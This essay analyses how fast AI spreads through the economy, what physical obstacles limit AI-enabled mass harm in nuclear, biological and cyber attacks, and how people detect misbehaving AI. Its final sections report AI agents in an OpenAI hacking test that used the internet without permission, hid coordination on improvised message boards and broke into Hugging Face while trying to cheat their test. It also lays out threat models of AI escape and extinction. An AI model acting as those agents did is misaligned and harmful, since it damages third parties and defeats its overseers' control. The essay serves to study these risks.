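The standard precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the large gains in productivity came only about forty years later. The economic historian Paul David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

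In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in order of production. This required new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers, and manufacturers had to learn what worked by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the owners who held back did so because electricity did little for a factory designed around steam, and not simply out of habit.

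*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, suggests a different reason for the delay. It finds that many manufacturers did not adopt electricity even though it brought large productivity gains, and highlights the role of finance and infrastructure. Both explanations can be right, since this study covers a later period, when engineers knew much better how to use electric motors.

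A mill owner needed a power line to the building and the money to buy motors, whereas a firm that wants to use AI already has an internet connection and can pay by the month. AI therefore avoids much of the delay that the North Carolina study describes, but firms still have to do the slow work of reorganising around the new technology. Forty years is probably too long an estimate for the spread of AI.

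### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 days, or about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, or 2.5 times faster.

The work that AI doesn't speed up now takes 40 of the 46 days, so further improvements to the AI can save at most six days. Halving the time spent waiting for a regulator or a supplier might save much more. The same arithmetic limits AI research, but a laboratory can reorganise its own work, while a drug company can't change how its regulator operates. The guide adds that AI often speeds up the wrong part of the job. Earlier technologies have already made many office tasks quick, and the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other outside constraints.

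Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2024, before most of the current debate. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a very intelligent AI system may likewise be short of something other than intelligence. He lists five things that could hold it back:

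- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and machines run no faster because the person studying them is clever.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and their unwillingness to take part.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

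Amodei expected AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around physical laws. He also thought AI would probably help build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the results.

The limits Amodei lists still leave room for very fast change. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up in a field where experiments are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of his list, but they expect the delays to last for decades. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought even Amodei was too confident in the limits, and doubted anyone could be sure that most of them couldn't be sped up or avoided. Amodei's list can't settle this disagreement because he doesn't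 measure how much each limit would slow progress.

### What firms have gained so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share saying yes to the same question rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years. If adoption instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, which is steepest in the middle, it would reach half in about three and a half years. Either would be much faster than electrification. However, the survey question counts a firm that uses AI only to edit emails the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

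McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring results. Among firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the account in which tools spread first and gains come later, after firms reorganise. But it is weak evidence on the size of the gains, because the 37% could include firms where AI raised profits much more than it had the year before. Competition can also pass the gains on to customers, and those gains wouldn't appear in profits.

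Programming should be close to the best case for rapid gains, because programmers adopted AI early and software is easy to distribute. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, the batches of code changes that programmers submit for review, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the finished versions that people can install, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match.

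These numbers are consistent with AI speeding up only part of the work. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else stayed the same, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been a little over a third of the work behind each release. This is a rough calculation, since 180% is the largest of the increases and some of the extra code may not have been worth writing. The downloads suggest another limit, since people don't have more time to use apps just because AI helps programmers write them.

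So the effect shrinks at each step from writing code to releasing software to people using it. These figures cover the first few years of a technology that is still improving, and factory owners in 1890 would have reported similar results. The figures support the claim that large gains take time, but they can't show whether this will take ten years or forty.

### How fast consumers took it up

Consumers have adopted generative AI quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. By August 2024, less than two years after its release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

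Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count people who have tried AI but don't measure how much they use it. Although 40% of adults had used AI, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. (The two ranges imply that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI.) A personal computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so fewer people bought one just to try it.

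Their guide distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which requires them to change what they do. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

The guide also argues that ChatGPT's early growth came from curious people trying it out and soon slowed, with users only doubling from 100 million to 200 million in the following year. This part of the reply looks weak now, because growth picked up again. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

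The reasoning models are also a less reassuring example than they seem, because the obstacle to their use disappeared with one product update. For most of a year, users had to choose them from a menu, and few did. GPT-5 made the choice automatically, and the guide says their use then rose dramatically. Redesigning a hospital is much harder than removing a menu, but it is difficult to tell in advance which obstacles will be easy to remove.

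### Sudden adoption

The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026 that economic output may rise abruptly rather than smoothly as AI improves. In his account, a business has little reason to buy a new technology until it is useful enough to justify the cost. After that point, the business's productivity rises very quickly, but only for a fairly short time. Smith calls the result "a whole bunch of little local Singularities", and cites Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) on electrification and Bartel (2005) on computerised machinery.

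The economy as a whole can still change slowly. Suppose 100 industries each take two years to convert to a new technology. If they start at evenly spaced times over forty years, about five are converting at any moment, and national statistics show a gradual rise. If they all start within five years, as many as 40 are converting at once and the whole process is over in seven years, even though each industry still takes two years.

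Electric motors had to become useful separately for spinning cotton, printing newspapers and milling steel. A new general AI model can improve at law, accounting and customer service at once, so AI may become useful in different sectors over a shorter period than earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the timing to remain spread out, because sectors differ in how much harm a mistake can do, how heavily governments regulate them and how much of their knowledge is unwritten.

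At Anthropic, AI took over most of the code-writing within sixteen months, while AI use among American firms in general rose gradually. If Smith is right, the gradual rise could continue for several years and then steepen sharply, which would be hard to foresee from the Census figures. He doesn't think this requires an intelligence explosion, since he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the current rate of progress.

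### Predictions that have aged

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She objects that we can learn about institutions from slow adoption, but little about the technology they are adopting. She also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing.

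Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people with simple tools are already close to the best possible performance at both. oliviahelens cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. The prediction concerned trained people, preferably in teams, so it hasn't failed yet. It will probably fail if the models keep improving after they reach parity.

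She cites a 2025 experiment on persuasion in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can persuade people to harm themselves. But it casts doubt on the idea that ordinary people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

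The essay's description of programming has held up less well. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. Pull requests have since doubled in a study by He and colleagues. Software releases have risen much less, which suggests that the essay's underlying point about the gap between benchmarks and useful results has held up better.

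The guide also said that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. The guide's statement is still true if recursive self-improvement means that no human is involved, but under the broader meaning it was out of date within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

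Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim in the essay that is harder to test, that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. oliviahelens objects that this counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in people. Her example is chess, where teams of a person and a computer once beat the strongest computers playing alone, but by around 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception because it rewards rapid calculation. She answers that AI also far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't depend on speed.

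### Where slow adoption gives people control

The essay's argument about safety rests on the claim that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many people can block the use of a new capability before it affects society. A hospital can refuse to buy a system, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and a regulator can withdraw its licence. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

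Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example. Waymo expanded carefully and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same pressure to filter out AI systems that misinterpret their instructions. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

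This works best when whoever deploys a system can tell when it fails and suffers as a result. A car crash, for example, is obvious, and people know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms were hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an argument about catastrophe, since armed forces may accept dangerous systems for fear that a rival will deploy them first.

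Even among civilian users, the most reckless may adopt a system much faster than average. If 99 firms in 100 wait for proof that the system is safe, the economy will change slowly, but the remaining firm can still cause an accident. Whether that accident becomes a catastrophe depends on how much access the firm has given the system and how well everyone else has protected themselves.

Deliberate misuse is an even clearer exception. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. Although they rely on diffusion to argue that jobs will change slowly, they base their argument about misuse on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

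Slow diffusion can favour attackers over defenders. A criminal group can start using a new model on the day it gets access, while a hospital has to find the money, hire someone who understands the problem and fix old equipment without interrupting care. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They expect openly available models to match the leading ones within months, so they want governments to spend heavily on protecting these places now. If institutions adopt AI slowly, many will probably be slow to adopt its defensive uses too, unless governments pay for them.

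The companies that build AI are the other major exception to slow adoption. A laboratory that gives a new model to its own staff is the inventor, product designer and customer at once. It needs no outside buyer, and often no regulator's permission, so the model can be doing important work within days. If such a system escaped its developers' control, slow adoption in banks and hospitals would not have held it back.

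The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed, on a small scale, that AI agents can cause harm before any customer adopts them. The agents responsible belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in its own evaluation. The claim that harm comes from deployment still holds if an evaluation with a path to the internet counts as deployment, but deployment of that kind can happen in an afternoon, and hospitals, insurers and regulators have no say in it.

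Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that a system can't remove the limits on its power by improving its own design, because many of those limits lie outside it, in other people's locks, laws and money. In their guide, they treat the economic and safety arguments as largely separate and say that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The evidence from firms supports the economic argument and makes a sudden economy-wide collapse in employment unlikely in the next few years, but it is much less reassuring about misuse or loss of control. The safety argument depends on people being able to control AI systems without first giving them the right aims, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible and not especially hard. How quickly businesses buy software has almost no bearing on whether they are right about that.

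## Physical obstacles to mass harm

Someone who wants to use AI to kill people doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it. That person, or an AI system with the same aim, still has to act in the physical world. A model can explain in seconds how something works, but getting the materials, doing the practical work and avoiding being caught take much longer. How much longer depends on the kind of attack.

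### Knowing and making

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much more than knowledge it can take to make a weapon. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion that the United States spent on it through 1945. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. About 130,000 people worked on the project, or roughly one American in a thousand.

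Physicists all over the world already knew the basic science behind the atomic bomb. German scientists were not very far behind the Americans in theory, but Germany never came close to producing the materials on an industrial scale. Wellerstein thinks this mattered much more than anything the German physicists misunderstood.

If an AI system had instantly done all of the Manhattan Project's research, including the work at Los Alamos, for free, the project's cost would have fallen by about 8%. This probably understates the possible savings, because better knowledge can also make factories cheaper. For example, the project spent $27 million on heavy-water plants as a backup for a reactor design that turned out to work. A better-informed project could have skipped those plants, but it would still have needed enormous factories.

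Obtaining materials was the main obstacle for the Manhattan Project. Another obstacle to mass harm is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't fully put into words. For example, biologists learn partly by practice to keep a sample clean or to see that cells are unhealthy. The risk of detection is also an obstacle, because a plan that needs many suppliers, helpers and months of work gives the authorities many chances to discover it. The Manhattan Project used about 0.9% of American electricity. A government at war could keep that secret, but a private group would find it almost impossible.

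AI helps an attacker least with obtaining materials. It can help more with tacit knowledge, by answering questions and looking at photographs of an experiment, and perhaps with avoiding detection, by doing work that would otherwise require accomplices. How much this help matters depends on how much physical work the attack involves.

| Kind of attack | Physical work for the attacker | Physical work for the defender |
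|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Very large factories and scarce materials | Guarding materials and watching for factories |
| Engineered pathogen | Skilled laboratory work, after which the pathogen copies itself | Making vaccines, shipping them and giving them to people |
| Computer attack | Almost none beyond running computers | Often only installing an update, sometimes replacing old equipment |

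### RAND's study of extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 study he led on whether AI could kill every human being. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try.

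Nuclear war came closest to supporting the team's hypothesis. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The team thinks that even if an AI system launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

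The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though a very difficult one to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought AI could probably help create and spread pathogens deadly enough to kill nearly everyone they reached. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

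In the climate scenario, ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, at least near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that every year, but an AI system would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors finding out.

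So the team couldn't rule out extinction in the pathogen and climate scenarios, and its case against the nuclear one depends on what would "most likely" happen. None of the three could happen by accident. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need all of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
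- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Of these obstacles, the need to operate without people is the hardest to overcome with software alone. Data centres depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. An AI system that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its own power. Robots could eventually do this work, but far too few capable ones exist today. The obstacle is strong for now, but it weakens as people automate more of industry. An AI system that understood this might wait to cause mass harm until it no longer needed people.

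*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, bases its objection largely on how long an AI system could wait. It argues that once people lose control, they will probably not get it back, so the system would have billions of years to carry out its plans. The system could order some people to kill others, and past genocides show that this doesn't take advanced technology.

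The reply is right that the obstacles RAND describes matter much less after a lasting loss of control. But it skips the earlier stage, in which an AI system would have to gain power over weapons, machines or large numbers of people while others could still resist. Many of the same obstacles would stand in its way then.

The RAND study also covers only threats that people already know about. Some people who expect extinction think a superintelligent AI would use something new, such as advanced nanotechnology, and the study's three scenarios can't rule that out. But nobody can work out how hard it would be to build a weapon that nobody has described, so this possibility is as hard to support as to refute.

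A nuclear war that left survivors would still be a catastrophe, and Vermeer calls it "cataclysmic". His study therefore gives good reasons to doubt that AI could easily kill everyone, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could contribute to mass death.

Vermeer opposes stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals and improve monitoring for pandemics. These measures would make it harder for either AI or people to cause mass death.

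### What novices achieved with AI

AI models already know a lot of biology. On test questions used by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with doctorates or similar experience answer 38% correctly, and the leading models now do far better. But AISI says that knowledge alone falls far short of the help an experienced researcher can give in a laboratory. The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than with the tools they already had.

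Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI helped novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

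The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the difference provides almost no evidence about whether AI helped.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made the participants somewhat less successful, or it may have more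 than doubled their chances.

For the three central tasks together, the same model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3. Since 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, this would mean about two extra successes for every hundred novices who spent eight weeks trying. The danger would depend mostly on how many people try.

The participants' opinions suggest why AI didn't help more. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands. AI users lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got technical details wrong, and novices have trouble spotting such mistakes. But tacit knowledge wasn't always as large an obstacle as the researchers expected. More than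 half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that scientists usually learn from a teacher.

### What the trial can't rule out

The trial was too small to provide much reassurance, because it could easily have missed an effect that matters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

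The trial also used old models, from mid-2025, before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. It can't show what novices could do with a model from late 2026, or with an AI agent connected to automated laboratory equipment. People have since become more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The participants also differed from real attackers. An organised group could work for years and include trained scientists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer and asking a useful follow-up question. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, didn't need to hide, and did the steps as separate exercises. A real attacker would have to overcome all the obstacles that the trial removed, so the trial's results can't be converted into a probability that an attack would succeed.

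Companies have to decide how to release new models before anyone can repeat such a trial with them. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer protein design and some other biology research abilities for general use in its most capable model. It said that without robust safety measures, these abilities could help people develop biological weapons.

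This caution is compatible with the trial's results. Anthropic is restricting tools for advanced research, while Hong and colleagues tested whether earlier models could teach beginners to do laboratory work. A company can also have good reason to restrict an ability before anyone has proved it dangerous, because taking it back may be impossible once many people have it.

RAND researchers have reached different conclusions about how far the danger has grown. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But the trial shows that people can receive a lot of guidance and still fail. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report from August 2026, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She could mean a majority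 of the dangerous thresholds or only the worst ones.

A March 2025 report by the American National Academies, cited in War on the Rocks, concluded that AI systems were too limited in complex biology to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. This was partly because developers had deliberately left some virus data out of a leading model's training. But the conclusion is more than a year and a half old, and copying an existing pathogen would not require a new design.

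### Attack and defence in biology

A RAND report of August 2025 by Casey Aveggio and colleagues describes five differences between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker. One of the five, which Chan and colleagues also stress, is the head start that a self-spreading virus has over a vaccine. Stephen Turner summarises the report in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions and need funding every year. An attacker can also choose one pathogen from more than 1,500 known to infect people, or an altered version, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Finally, an attacker can try again after failing, but a single failure of defence could be disastrous.

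Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge than attackers because they have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly with other scientists. Turner considers this advantage slight and expects it to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI improves.

The defenders' position may be better than a score of four to one suggests, because an attacker who can't make a pathogen can't use any of the other four advantages. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. Failure is also worse for attackers than the list implies, since a failed attempt can lead the police to them. But these points show why the difficulty of access matters, and AI might reduce that difficulty. Reading a genome is also much easier than making a working pathogen, so the historical record is only modestly reassuring.

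Distance would protect people much less from a biological attack than from a nuclear explosion. According to the Hoover Institution, the American military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain in 1966 and took nearly four months to find the last one. The missing bomb stayed where it had fallen, but a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory could spread to another continent in that time.

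Governments and companies can make the materials harder to get. Firms that make DNA to order check orders against databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls this screening increasingly insufficient. In late 2025, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that most commercial screening programs failed to detect. The Commission also points out that no federal framework in the United States requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model.

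Guerra's report recommends nine measures to control access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter people from trying. She wants scientists to keep producing the data they need to cure diseases, but would give only legitimate researchers access to the data most open to misuse. This would slow some useful research, and someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate. The report also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, because an attack is less attractive if people can contain it quickly.

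Vaccine makers can shorten part of their delay by using mRNA. Once scientists know what they are fighting, makers can switch an mRNA vaccine from one disease to another by changing only the RNA sequence. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the US health department nevertheless ended about $500 million of mRNA research funding in August 2025.

Other defences avoid the delay. Turner mentions equipment that disinfects air and surfaces, which protects against many diseases. Building owners can install this equipment before an outbreak, without knowing which pathogen will cause it. The difficulty is persuading them to pay for protection against an attack that may never happen.

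### Computer attacks

Attacking a computer network requires no laboratory or rare materials, and copying a successful program costs almost nothing. An AI system can do most of the work itself, so its ability translates into results much more directly than in biology.

AISI measures this with simulated networks that the models try to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step simulation that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step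 simulation in 3 of 10.

In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the computer security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both of these models did better than that trend predicted. But the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. The models started with access to the networks and faced no penalty for setting off security alarms. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against a well-defended system.

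OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, included better-protected software. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a danger threshold in its safety policy. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach it. OpenAI says a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks.

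This is OpenAI's own assessment of what Astra can do when the company allows it. OpenAI decided that its safeguards made a release acceptable, with access to the most advanced security abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including software that monitors conversations, have to catch the rest, and they matter a great deal because a patient attacker can keep trying.

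Such safeguards don't protect people from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in computer security, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the same gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear in early 2027. The gap might be larger for abilities at this level, but restricting access probably gives defenders months rather than years.

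### When more effort helps the defender

AI could help defenders use that time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, published by the policy institute GovAI, examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. In its simple model of attacks on software, extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

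| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools give attackers more flaws to exploit when attackers and defenders both find few of them, but hardly any are left once both find nearly all. If AI takes software from the top of the table to the bottom, it could eventually make computers much safer, but the period in between would be dangerous.

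The example assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it, that they search as hard as attackers do, and that no new flaws appear. A large software company may come close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff doesn't. If the hospital hasn't installed a fix that its supplier has published, the fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Medicine has no equivalent of a software update that reaches a billion people overnight, so this reason for optimism applies much less to pathogens.

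### From a network to mass death

Computer attacks can be very damaging without killing many people. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, compromised a real company's systems but injured nobody. To cause mass death, an attacker has to use computers to affect something physical, such as a power grid, a water supply or medical equipment. The attacker then faces physical obstacles: equipment differs from site to site, many machines have safety devices that work without software, and engineers can disconnect a system or operate it by hand.

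These obstacles are easier to overcome at one site than at hundreds at once. An attack that cut power across a whole country for a long time could kill many people by interrupting water, heating and medical care, especially if it also damaged equipment that takes months to replace. AISI's industrial simulation is a reason to take this risk seriously, although taking over an undefended simulation is much easier than damaging many real plants while their engineers try to stop the attack.

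A computer attack could also make another kind of attack easier. According to Vermeer's list, an AI system would have to gain control of physical systems and hide its actions, and breaking into computers could help with both. An attacker might also steal the biological data that Guerra wants to reserve for legitimate scientists. The attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, but would have removed one obstacle to starting it.

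## Whether people notice and stop AI systems that go wrong

Physical obstacles can give people time to respond to an AI system that is doing harm. To use that time, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, act, repair the damage, and make sure the problem can't start again.

People don't always need to finish one step before starting the next. An engineer can switch off a misbehaving machine without knowing what is wrong with it, and that is often the right thing to do. But nobody switches off a machine that seems to be working normally, so a delay in noticing delays every later step. In 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations' computers during tests, and the records of these incidents show roughly how long each step took.

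### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on duty traced to agents in a hacking test. They also found the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

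Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed an internal service. This time staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day, and the attack began on 11 July.

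OpenAI's staff noticed the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but they didn't understand it. Different people knew different parts of what had happened, and they treated the crash as a security fault to repair. The decision of 27 June also seems less strange given that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, through security software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from everyday noise. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff closed the weaknesses the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They locked the remaining agents out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were or which model was running them.

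AI also helped Hugging Face understand what had happened. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events left by the attacker in hours instead of the usual days. The staff had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own computers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had reached any of its data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own evidence. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach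 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

For those five days the public did not know who was responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that blamed the wrong country for such an attack could do more damage than the agents did.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the attack faded. About 700 agents had taken part. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended them. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until eight days later, so the stop seems to have been luck rather than a decision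 to intervene. The attack had already died down considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The agents' narrow purpose also limited the damage. They were trying to cheat on their test, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They reached only five datasets of customer content, which were apparently connected to the tests. Agents with the same access but a destructive purpose could have done much more harm before Monday morning.

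### From the alert to the off switch

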